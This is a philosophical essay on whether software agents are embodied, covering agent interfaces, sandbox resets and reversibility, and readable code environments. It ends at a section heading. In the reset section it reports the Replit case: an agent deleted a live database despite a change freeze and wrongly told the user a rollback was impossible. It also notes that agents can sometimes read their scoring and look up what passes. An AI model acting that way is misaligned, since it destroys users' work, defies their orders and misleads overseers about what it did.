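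Right-handed scissors are hard to use with the left hand. A right hand's natural squeeze presses the blades together, but a left hand's tends to push them apart, so the paper folds instead of being cut cleanly. A left-handed person can learn to squeeze the other way, and she can infer a good deal from her sore thumb about the hand the maker had in mind. Without a hand of her own, she would have only the shape of the handles to infer it from.

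A blind person can use a web page designed for sight with the help of a screen reader. The software reads out a form's fields, and she fills them in, relying on hearing and touch. The visual layout affects her only when it gets in her way, as when the instructions refer to "the green button on the right".

The agent's position is closer to that of a cat that opens a door by hanging from the handle. Door handles are placed at a height that suits human hands, so how high the cat has to jump depends on human bodies. The cat has learned about the handle and its own weight, but nothing about what it is to have a human hand. An agent's clicks depend on human hands in the same indirect way. Premise 3 is wrong to count this causal history as part of what the agent is doing now.

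A defender could make the weaker claim that agents inherit human conventions rather than human embodiment. This is more plausible, and comparisons of agents with and without a screen give it some support.

### Commands redesigned for a model

The best-known early attempt to replace the human layout was SWE-agent, a system for fixing bugs in code repositories. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new category of user with their own needs, and they called an interface designed for those needs an agent-computer interface. For instance, a person can skim past clutter, but a model has to process everything on the screen, which takes computation and may distract it.

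GPT-4 Turbo had a small set of commands added to the ordinary Linux command line. One opened a file and showed at most 100 lines of it. Another replaced a range of lines and immediately displayed the result, and a checker rejected edits that broke the code's syntax. Searches returned short summaries, but if there were more than 50 results, the system showed only a suggestion to narrow the search.

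SWE-agent solved 18.0 per cent of 300 bug-fixing tasks with a worked example and 16.3 per cent without one. With only the ordinary command line, the same model solved 11.0 per cent with an example and 7.3 per cent without. The fair comparison is therefore a gain of 7 percentage points with an example or 9 without. Yang and colleagues emphasise a gain of 10.7 points, but they get it by comparing SWE-agent with an example to the command line without one.

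Yang and colleagues also tested a search tool modelled on code editors for people, which showed matches one at a time and had a command for moving to the next. A programmer would probably look at a few matches and then try a better search, but the model tended to go through every one until it had used up its budget or context window. It solved 12.0 per cent of the tasks with this tool and 15.7 per cent with no special search tool, a difference of 11 tasks.

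The new interface kept some features of a person's editor, such as a 100-line window with commands for scrolling up and down. People need a window because screens and eyes are limited, whereas the model did better with one because whole files filled its input with irrelevant text. Showing the full file reduced its score to 12.7 per cent.

The SWE-agent team later released a smaller agent and explained that more capable models no longer needed many of the special tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes this agent as about 100 lines of code that give the model only the command line, and reports a score above 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. That score can't be compared with the 18 per cent because the tasks are different and the models are newer.

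The command line is also adapted to human hands. Commands such as "ls" and "cp" have short names because people had to type them, often on slow machines.

### The same task with and without a screen

To test whether the human layout matters, researchers must keep the task the same and change only the interface. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues did this in *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) with 440 tasks, such as renaming tracks in an audio editor, across 18 desktop programs. Some agents could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. Others could use only a library of commands for each program and were not allowed to edit the files directly.

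In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran a similar comparison on tasks from computer vision and robotics. They built software that showed a three-dimensional scene on a screen and let an agent navigate it with buttons for moving and turning. They then offered the same operations as text commands. The table gives scores out of 100, which are comparable only within a row.

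| Task and model | Through a screen | Through commands |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs, GPT-5.4 (Zhou and colleagues) | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Desktop programs, Claude Opus 4.7 (Zhou and colleagues) | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Desktop programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Zhou and colleagues) | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| Finding a place from a description, Gemini Flash (Aggarwal and Welleck) | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Finding a place by asking a guide, Gemini Flash (Aggarwal and Welleck) | 63.4 | 67.4 |
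| Selecting part of a 3D scene, Gemini Flash (Aggarwal and Welleck) | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Selecting objects in a video, Gemini Flash (Aggarwal and Welleck) | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The screen more than doubled GPT-5.4's score in Zhou and colleagues' study but made hardly any difference in Aggarwal and Welleck's. The likely reason is that Aggarwal and Welleck gave both versions the same operations, whereas Zhou and colleagues' command libraries were incomplete and could satisfy only 37.6 per cent of the conditions that the tests checked. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the libraries, the best command-line agent's score rose from 48.2 to 69.3 per cent, above every agent that used a screen. They describe this score as an upper bound because they used the tests to find out what was missing.

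A screen made for people helped these agents mainly because programmers had made everything a person might need available through it. The screen also supplied conventions. Someone who adds an object through a menu gets its default name automatically, while a command-line agent may have to work out what the name should have been. Zhou and colleagues found failures of this kind and note that users of the graphical interface often inherit such conventions without noticing. An agent that uses the menu also inherits the convention second-hand, in the form of a program's rule for naming things.

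Agents work more slowly through screens than through command lines. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents on 343 shared tasks. The two screen agents passed more tasks but took 288 and 622 seconds on average, while the command-line agent took 141. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that on phones, command-line agents beat all the screen agents and needed 10.7 steps, compared with 18.6 for the screen agents. Its 45 tasks were chosen to favour commands, and many required filtering or combining items from several apps.

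Agents that have both kinds of interface tend to mix them. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) found that commands made up 40.7 per cent of a model's actions on one set of desktop tasks and 55.1 per cent on another. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of a single software task, just six of 21 runs used only the special tools the researchers had attached.

### Websites that offer tools to agents

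Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in November 2024 as a standard way for programs to offer tools to language models. A railway could use it to offer a function that takes two stations and a date and returns a list of trains, so that a model could search for trains without using a calendar or buttons.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested AI agents on 91 tasks in four simulated online shops, using four models. One agent clicked through the shops' pages, which it read as accessibility trees, and another called the shops' functions through MCP. The MCP agent had an average F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the browsing agent. F1 falls when an agent misses products it should have found or returns ones it shouldn't have. The MCP agent also used about 140,000 tokens and took 62 seconds per task, while the browsing agent used about 241,000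 tokens and took 291 seconds.

Part of the gain may come from better search, because the MCP shops had a search engine that matched products by meaning, while the browsing agent had to use each shop's own search box. On vague requests, such as finding a keyboard suited to working away from home, the browsing agent did slightly better, scoring 0.63 against the MCP agent's 0.59. The evidence for MCP is clearer in filling the cart and checking out, where the MCP agent scored 0.92 against 0.77.

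Some tools for agents are still named after what a hand does with a mouse. A common MCP server for controlling browsers, listed in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), offers functions called browser_click, browser_drag and browser_hover. Hovering means resting the pointer on something without clicking, which makes sense for a hand on a mouse. The model writes the function's name, and the harness carries out the action.

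A newer proposal, WebMCP, lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. Brosset (2026) explains in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* that the site's programmers write ordinary JavaScript functions and the browser translates them into MCP's format. Chrome for Developers (2026) gives the example of a date_pick tool for a booking form whose calendar an agent might not understand. The site declares what the tool is for, so the agent doesn't have to guess its purpose from the look of a button.

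In October 2026 WebMCP was still a proposed standard. Chrome had offered it since version 149 in an origin trial, a public test that websites can join. An agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has any tools. The design keeps the page made for people, since the tools run visibly on it and Chrome for Developers expects a person to be present. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) proposes going further by redesigning software itself for machines to call, and treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a transitional stage.

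### Whether the agent gains affordances of its own

Barandiaran and Almendros write that tools define the "bodies", interfaces and environments of agents built on language models. They put "bodies" in quotation marks themselves, and they deny that ChatGPT has a sensorimotor body, meaning one whose actions change what it senses next.

Their remark groups together tools that are worth distinguishing. The railway's date_pick tool exists only on the railway's page, and the railway can withdraw it, so it is more like a door handle than a hand. SWE-agent's edit command belongs to the harness and stays with the agent from one repository to the next, so it is more plausibly part of something like a body.

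Both kinds of tool offer the agent its own affordances, at least in the relational sense that Warren measured. A 100-line window suited GPT-4 Turbo the way a step of a certain height suits a leg of a certain length, and that fit stopped mattering when the models changed. The human layout was designed around human bodies and wasn't the agent's body, so removing it leaves the agent no less embodied. A strict follower of Gibson could still reject the word "affordance", because in his theory an animal perceives what its surroundings offer by moving through them, whereas a model learns what a tool offers by reading a description that somebody wrote.

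The calendar matters for a different reason under the sensorimotor theory. To reach a date in December, an agent has to click an arrow, see November replace October, and click again. Each action changes what it sees next in a regular way. With date_pick, the agent sends the date once and gets back a confirmation. The tool is faster and probably more reliable, but it removes most of the exploring that the theory counts as perception. This difference is contingent, because designers choose which of the two to offer. A designer who wanted an agent to meet the theory's requirements would keep the calendar and accept a slower booking.

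## Resets, exact replay and actions that cannot be undone

A reset returns a software environment to an earlier state. If an agent breaks a test copy of a railway's website, programmers can restore the copy to how it was an hour earlier, and the agent along with it if they like. A passenger can correct a wrong date in the website's booking calendar, but once she has missed her train, nobody can put her back on the platform before it left. Resets invite the objection that nothing can matter to an agent in such a setting, because nothing there is ever lost for good.

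### Saving and restoring a sandbox

When language models only answered questions, the harness could undo a step by deleting the last part of the text and calling the model again. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that this isn't enough for an agent that changes a real computer system. If the agent has deleted a file, removing the command from its record doesn't bring the file back.

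Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in the booking form, and there are two repairs it could try.

1. Snapshot: between two actions, the sandbox software saves the files and the memory of the running programs.
2. Restore: if the first repair fails its tests, the software puts the saved files back and resumes the saved programs, and the agent tries the second repair.
3. Fork: the software can instead start two copies from the same snapshot and let the agent try one repair in each.
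4. Replay: without a suitable snapshot, the software can start from the beginning and run all the recorded actions again in order.

The saved files and the saved memory have to match. Restoring only the files may leave a running program holding the contents of a file that no longer exists, while restoring only the memory resumes the program among files that have changed since. Many coding agents restore their files with Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of code, but Git doesn't save running programs. Recovering those requires replaying earlier actions, which is slow. When Dong and colleagues measured a system that copied files and replayed actions, one restore took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent on the replay.

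Their own system saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. On average, one step of a coding task changed 12.2 per cent of the memory and about 0.005 per cent of the files. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds on average, and the system could fork up to 64 copies from one snapshot. Speed matters because some harnesses search through many possible solutions and constantly return to earlier states, and because training often starts many attempts from the same state.

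Dong and colleagues couldn't simply copy a program's open connections to the outside world when they took a snapshot of it. The usual software for calling a language model keeps such a connection open, so they moved that software into a separate program that the snapshot leaves out.

### What goes back, and whether the agent can tell

A reset can return the environment, the agent or both to an earlier state. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a feature that resets only the environment. The software backs up each file before the agent's editing tools change it, and a developer's program can later restore the old version while leaving the conversation as it was. The feature restores the environment only partly, because it doesn't track changes the agent makes through shell commands. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a menu lets the user restore either the code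 alone or both the code and the conversation.

Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a feature that returns an agent's session to an earlier point. If a user has made requests A, B and C, a developer can rewind to just before B. B and C stay in the log, but the harness leaves them out of what it sends to the model, which "effectively forgets" them. The feature also restores the session's files, but not outside systems that the agent has changed. With Replit's coding agent, a rollback discards later edits and database changes as well as the AI's conversation context, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack.

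| What goes back | Example | What the agent finds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Anthropic's file checkpointing | Its record mentions edits that are missing from the files |
| The agent | Google's rewind, after a change to an outside system | A change that it has no record of making |
| Both | Replit's rollback | Files and a record that agree with each other |

In all three examples, a user or a developer triggers the reset. An agent can also trigger one if its harness offers a command for it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent requests a restore and a separate program, which the agent can't alter, allows or refuses it.

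If only an agent's files have been reset, the agent can discover this by opening one and finding its edit missing, although a colleague might also have removed the edit. If only the agent has been reset, it may find finished work that it doesn't remember doing. If both have been reset, its memory matches the files. A clock that had jumped forward by an hour might then reveal the reset, unless the harness set the clock back too. The harness could also tell the agent. Whoever builds the harness therefore determines what the agent can know about its own resets.

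### Why the same run rarely happens twice

Restoring a snapshot gives an agent the same starting point, but the agent may then act differently. For an exact replay, the harness has to supply every input as it was the first time, including web pages, messages and the time of day. The model's weights and software must also be the same. Because a model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, the replay also needs the same seed, the number from which the computer generates its sequence of random draws.

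A developer can remove the random choice of tokens by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this in 2025 by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, none of them more than 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

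The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. An agent's actions, such as which train it books, could therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

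Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order stayed the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 answers from 26 to 42 seconds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also change a model's output. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

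A harness can replay a run by recording what the model wrote and playing it back without calling the model. This shows what the agent did, but it doesn't make the agent choose again. The replay also works only if the environment responds as it did the first time. A replayed booking, for example, fails if somebody has since taken the seat.

### How reversible an action is

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define reversibility by what an agent can do for itself. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. The degree of reversibility within K steps is

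φ(s, a, K) = sup over π of P(the agent returns to s within K steps, given that it took a in s).

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and "sup" means the best probability that any policy can achieve. The K steps include the action itself, which leaves K − 1 steps for getting back. A value of 1 means the agent can be sure of returning, and 0 means it can't return. In a world without chance, these are the only possible values.

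Take an agent that deletes a file of which there is a backup. Let q be the probability that the backup is intact and p the probability that one attempt to restore from an intact backup succeeds. If the attempts are independent and there is no other way to recover the file, the best policy is to keep trying, and

φ = q·[1 − (1 − p)^(K−1)].

With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the agent has an 86 per cent chance of recovering the file with one attempt and a 94 per cent chance with two. More attempts can't raise the chance above 95 per cent, because they don't help if the backup is damaged.

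Surprisingly, deleting a file without a backup has φ = 1 under this definition, provided the agent can write files and K is large enough. Some sequence of keystrokes would reproduce the file exactly, and the best policy is the one that happens to type it, even if nobody knows what to type. Grinsztajn and colleagues also define reversibility for a fixed policy, which gives a more sensible result. Under that definition, the same deletion can be reversible for one agent and irreversible for another. If the file was a key made of 100 random bits and the agent has no copy, a million guesses would find it with a probability of less than one in 10²⁴. But if the file's text is still in the agent's context window, the agent can write it out again.

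Whether an agent can undo sending an email depends on what the state s includes. If s describes only the sender's mailbox, the agent can return to s by deleting the sent copy. If s includes the recipient's inbox, the agent needs a mail system that can withdraw messages. If s includes what the recipient knows, φ is 0 for every K once she has read the message. Some mail programs let people "undo" sending for a few seconds by delaying the message until that time is up.

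Calculating φ exactly is usually too hard, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it from the order of events. In recordings of a room, the whole vase always appears before the broken one, which suggests that the break can't be undone. They train a network to judge which of two observations came first, and use its judgements to calculate φ̄, which is how often s follows the state that the action leads to. They prove that, for a fixed policy, φ̄ is at least half of φ. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the agent has at most a one in ten chance of returning to s under that policy. The method can mistake a habitual order for an irreversible one, for example when an agent always types its name before the date but could do the reverse. To avoid this, they rely on the agent varying its behaviour as it learns.

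### Learning without somebody to reset the world

When an agent learns a game by trial and error, a program usually restarts the game after each attempt. No program can do this for a robot, so if it knocks a cup off the table, somebody has to pick the cup up. Researchers on reset-free learning try to make the robot do the resetting itself. Leave No Trace, a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, trains the agent to return to where it started as well as to do the task. The agent also learns to estimate how well it could get back, which *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes as a "reset value function". *When to Ask for Help* (2022) likewise trains one policy to do the task and another to go back. It adds a classifier that flags states from which the agent probably can't return, so that the agent can ask a person to step in.

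*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes Grinsztajn and colleagues' method because noticing that an action is irreversible is little use to an agent that has already taken it. Its own method keeps a running estimate of the chance of returning to an earlier state within K steps, and adds an explicit rollback for moves that turn out badly.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested the limits of such methods by making a hazard progressively harder to escape, until the agent could no longer overcome the forces pulling it in. Every method without outside resets eventually got stuck, including Leave No Trace and the rollback method, while learners that received outside resets kept learning steadily. An agent can learn to use a way back if one exists, but otherwise it needs outside help.

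### Where the sandbox ends

A snapshot covers only the system it was taken from. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. It saves a snapshot, gets the school's approval, chooses a supplier and authorises payment. Then it restores the snapshot to compare another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or order a second laptop, while the first supplier still expects to be paid. They propose keeping a record of authorisations that the agent can't alter and that restoring a snapshot doesn't change.

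Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to put it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the third condition even if every server still has a perfect backup, so they count it as irreversible.

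Two researchers sorted 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol into five classes. Of the 203 tools that weren't harmless to call, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are rough drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 tools, again with AI suggestions, 75 kept the same class and 67 moved to a less reversible one.

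Restoring a snapshot can also delete other people's work. If a colleague has added a paragraph to a file since the agent changed it, restoring the old version removes her paragraph. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this happened whenever somebody had worked on the file in the meantime. Merging the old and new versions saved the colleague's work if she had changed a different paragraph from the agent. The measure φ does not reflect this loss, because it counts any return to s as a success.

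*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has acted, only different tools, not a better model or prompt, can make the action easier to undo. For example, an email tool could hold messages back before sending them, and a payment tool could offer refunds.

A well-known accident with a coding agent turned out to be reversible. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the app's live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically and improved its rollback system.

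φ was high all along, but if Lemkin had followed the policy of believing the agent, his chance of getting the data back would have been close to zero. He did get it back, but he lost the time he had spent thinking it was gone.

### Whether anything is at stake

The objection from resets can be set out in steps:

1. A situation has meaning for an agent only if something is at stake for it.
2. Something is at stake for an agent only if it could lose something for good.
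3. In a world that somebody can reset, nothing is lost for good.
4. Software agents act in worlds that somebody can reset.
5. So no situation has meaning for a software agent.

Premise 1 is close to what enactivists believe about sense-making. Premise 4 is true of a sealed sandbox but false of an agent that sends emails or pays for laptops. That does little to strengthen the case for the agent, however, because the losses fall on other people. The database was Lemkin's and the money was the school's. The savings from undoing mistakes also go to other people. According to the documentation for Cline, another coding agent, with snapshots "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero", but this means the cost to the programmer.

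Premise 2 is too strong, because a headache matters to the person who has it even if it is gone by evening and leaves no trace. A defender of the argument can reply that the person has still lost an afternoon for good, and that in a world with resets, a reset could restore even the afternoon.

Suppose someone outside a field can return it and the mouse in it to exactly how they were at dawn, and does so whenever the mouse dies. The mouse doesn't know this. When an owl dives at it, it runs for its hole as any mouse would, and it is just as hungry at noon. It seems clear that its life still matters to it. If so, the argument fails, because a reset from outside doesn't remove stakes.

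The measure of reversibility helps to locate the mistake because it counts only the agent's own actions. Once the owl has caught the mouse, nothing the mouse can do will return the world to how it was that morning. The outsider can do so with a reset, but the reset isn't one of the mouse's actions. The argument requires premises 2 and 3 to be about the same kind of loss, but premise 2 is about what the agent can lose and premise 3 is about what is lost from the outsider's point of view.

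The mouse has reason to flee the owl even if an outsider will later reset the field, because being caught hurts whatever happens afterwards. Dentists sometimes give patients a sedative that stops them from remembering the treatment, and they still numb the tooth. The day before the reset also still happened, even though the outsider has put the field back as it was. With software, even the outsider can lose something in a reset. If a harness restores a snapshot and deletes the log, the erased run may never occur again, because replay is so rarely exact.

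If the outsider could reset the field but never did, the mouse's life would be the same in every detail as that of a mouse in an ordinary field. It would be strange if an unused power could take away that life's meaning, so whatever force the objection has must come from resets that actually happen.

The mouse has something at stake because it is alive, so its case gives no reason to think that a software agent does. An enactivist can accept everything so far and reply that what matters is whether a history can build up in the creature. At dawn the mouse is already thin from the winter and avoids the ditch where a weasel once chased it. Its past has changed its body and habits, and the coming day will change them a little more. Frequent resets of the creature itself do seem to matter, because if the outsider reset the mouse along with the field every second, it would never finish eating a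 seed or reach its hole, and it would be hard to say that it was leading a life at all.

If this reply is right, it matters which part is reset. A booking agent that starts each task with an empty context and the same weights is like the mouse with very short days. An agent whose files are reset while its record continues can still build up a history, at least in its notes. In training by trial and error, the game may restart many thousands of times while the weights keep a trace of every round. Resetting the world then allows the learner to gather so much experience. This also fits Weinstein and colleagues' principle of groundedness, since the experience is the learner's own.

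For the enactivist, the lack of an accumulated history is a contingent difference, because programmers decide what a reset erases and could let an agent keep everything. They could also restore its old weights at any time, which nobody knows how to do with a mouse. But if the mouse in the field has something to lose, a backup can't be what prevents an agent from having something to lose too. The enactivist has to rely on a different requirement, precariousness, which a creature meets if it would fall apart when it stopped maintaining itself. By contrast, a record that a harness stores on a disk stays there whether or not the agent does anything.

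## Environments whose code, logs and state can be read

An agent can usually read the record its harness keeps for it on disk. In a code repository it can read much more, including the program it is supposed to repair. People and animals can seldom read the rules their surroundings follow, so software environments may seem too easy to require the skills that 4E theories describe.

Suppose an agent is repairing a test copy of the railway's booking site.

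| What the agent opens | What it can find there |
|---|---|
| Source code | The rule the site applies to a travel date |
| Configuration | Which database of fares the test copy uses |
| Logs | The time of each refused booking and the error behind it |
| Process state | Which programs are running and how much memory they use |
| Version history | Who last changed the rule, when, and what it was before |

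A cricketer running to catch a high ball has nothing like this. The ball's path depends on its speed, angle and spin and on the wind. Physicists know the equations, but nobody has written them on the ball, and she wouldn't have time to solve them if somebody had. She watches how the ball seems to move and adjusts her running. In a video game, a ball may fall because a program keeps repeating two lines:

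```
vy = vy - 9.8 * dt
y  = y + vy * dt
```

Here y is the ball's height, vy its upward speed and dt the length of one time step. An agent that reads these lines and knows the ball's starting height and speed can calculate when the ball will land before the ball moves.

### Reading a rule instead of testing for it

A railway promises that passengers can book up to 84 days ahead. On 7 October 2026, a passenger complains that the site won't sell her a ticket for 30 December, which is exactly 84 days away.

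An agent that can only use the booking form has to try dates to find out how far ahead the site takes bookings. It knows that the site accepts today's date and refuses one 365 days ahead, and it assumes a single cut-off in between. It can search efficiently by trying the middle of the remaining range each time and discarding half. The site refuses 182 days ahead, refuses 91, accepts 45, accepts 68 and refuses 79. It then accepts 73, 76, 77 and 78, so after nine tries the agent concludes that the site takes bookings up to 78 days ahead.

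This is wrong. An agent with the repository can search for the error message and find the function that produces it:

```
def can_book(travel_date, today):
    if (travel_date.month, travel_date.day) == (12, 25):
        return False    # no trains on Christmas Day
    return 0 <= (travel_date - today).days < 84
```

The date 79 days ahead was Christmas Day. The real cut-off is 83 days, because the last line has "<" where it should have "<=". An agent using the form could have found its mistake by trying 80 days, but it would have had to test every date to rule out further exceptions. The agent with the code sees both rules at once. It can also check the version history to see whether a programmer introduced the "<" by accident or on purpose.

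In some test environments, an agent can also read how its work will be scored, so it can look up what will pass instead of solving the task.

### The argument from resistance

*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) draws on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to argue that skilful coping is more basic than thinking. Someone leaving a room normally just goes out, without considering the door as an object with a function. What she has learned about a city has changed how it looks to her, and isn't a list of facts in her head. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, took a related approach to building robots. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot only has to sense it appropriately and often enough. His robot Allen avoided people by moving away from whatever its sonar was detecting at the time.

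Their views suggest an objection, though neither of them was writing about agents in repositories. If embodied cognition is skill at coping with a world that resists us and that no description fully captures, then an agent that can read a full description of its world doesn't need that skill, because it can work out what to do from the description.

Dreyfus makes a similar complaint about the "micro-worlds" of early AI, where researchers decided in advance which few features could be relevant. One of his later examples is Pengi, a program that played a video game in which players and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. When a block came close, a rule determined the response. "No skill is involved", Dreyfus writes, and no learning either. But Pengi's programmers had decided what mattered and built in the responses, and the program didn't read the game's code. Dreyfus criticises Brooks's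 robots for much the same reason, although they moved through real rooms. His complaint is therefore about agents that can respond only to a fixed set of features, and it doesn't show that a readable world requires no skill.

Chess is a better test of that claim. Its rules fit on a few pages and every player knows them, yet it takes years to learn to play well. The objector must either claim only that a fully described world requires no bodily skill, or deny that chess players are skilled.

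### Whether readable means known

An agent can't always work out what a program will do by reading it, though the objection also assumes that it can. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever charges a passenger twice.

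The proof starts by supposing that some procedure could always detect whether a program charges a passenger twice. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P in isolation, ignores the result, and then charges a passenger twice. The new program double charges exactly when P finishes, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

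Rice's theorem still allows anyone to understand many individual programs, including the booking function. Strictly, it applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a procedure could in principle check them all, but one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Running a program doesn't always show how it will behave, because one that hasn't finished yet may still finish. The theorem is therefore a good reply to the claim that being able to read a program means knowing what it will do, but a poor argument that software requires embodied skill, since it applies equally to a mathematician working with pencil and paper.

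In practice, size is a more common obstacle. A context window of one million tokens holds a twentieth of a repository with two million lines of about ten tokens each. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, classified the actions in 143,209 runs by coding agents. With the same general-purpose harness, Claude Opus 4.6 used a command for printing selected lines in 6.9 per cent of its file reads, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 57.7 per cent. An agent that reads only selected lines has to judge which ones matter before seeing them.

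Dreyfus's own argument helps to defend the agent. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, thought a few million stored facts would give computers common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation. An agent working in a repository faces that problem even if it can read every line. Dreyfus could still deny that agents solve it by skilful coping, because they search text and reason about it, and he thinks coping at its best involves no representations. But that objection concerns the agent rather than its environment, and it would apply just as well to a language model controlling a robot in a kitchen.

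People can also have complete access to a system's state and still be far from understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated chip of the kind used in early home computers. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record the state of each one while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were needed for some games but not others.

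Each of these transistors does a small job, such as part of an addition, that isn't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of a few transistors also tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they weren't directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording judged that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding of the chip.

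"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand very well. They know that its transistors form logic gates, that gates form adders, and that adders belong to the unit that does arithmetic. An agent with source code is closer to the engineer, because programmers have already divided the program into named files and functions. An agent with only a copy of the computer's memory would be closer to the neuroscientist. The study shows that access to every state isn't enough for understanding, but not that source code is equally hard to understand.

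### How agents divide their effort between reading and running

Software agents needed to sense their surroundings long before language models controlled them. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) argued that no softbot, or software robot, could have a complete and correct model of a real operating system, because such systems are too large and keep changing. Their softbot Rodney could treat a statement as true, false or unknown, and it sensed its surroundings through ordinary commands, such as the one that lists the files in a folder. It also had to distinguish finding something out from making it true. If a user asked for the file named "core-dump", a careless planner could satisfy the request by renaming a paper she was writing to "core-dump". If the next step was to delete the file with that name, she would lose her paper. Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence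 without Robots*, mentions planning with incomplete information among the problems this work raised.

Today's coding agents also reread files often. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), between 44 and 48 per cent of the file reads by trained agents were of files they had already read. This fits Brooks's advice to consult the world instead of a stored model. Some of the rereads followed edits to the file, but others may only show that the agent made poor use of it the first time.

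In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) measured what agents learn by running code. He analysed 29,260 sessions of his own coding agents and found that 25.8 per cent of the lines of code they wrote were in short programs that they ran once and never saved. In one session, an agent needed to know how the messaging service Telegram responds to a request for a new channel. It ran a program that created a channel and printed the response, then wrote code to extract the channel's identifier from responses of that form.

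Monperrus also traced where the names and numbers in 24,957 edits had first appeared. In 11.6 per cent of the edits, at least one came from the output of a program the agent had run. Another 31.4 per cent contained nothing from a run but did contain something the agent had first seen when a command printed an existing file. He attributes the remaining 57.0 per cent to prior knowledge, but this group includes edits that used something the agent had read with the harness's own file-reading tool, so reading probably contributed to more than 31.4 per cent of edits. The figure for running is also too low if agents often changed code because of an error without copying anything from the message.

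Other studies find a similar mixture. Reading files made up 23 to 32 per cent of actions for the models that Badertdinov and Golubev compared in detail. When Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort was raised from the lowest to the highest level tested, its average number of actions rose from 31 to 54, and more than half of the increase was exploring and reading. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents spent the first few steps mostly reading and searching, and then mostly wrote and ran code. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents that wrote tests early were more likely to succeed, though this may be because tests are easier to write for easy problems.

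Agents would have little reason to run a program if they could tell what it does by reading it. But these figures don't prove that agents need to run code, because training and instructions also lead them to do so. Monperrus, for example, had told his agents to write tests and check their results.

### What stays closed

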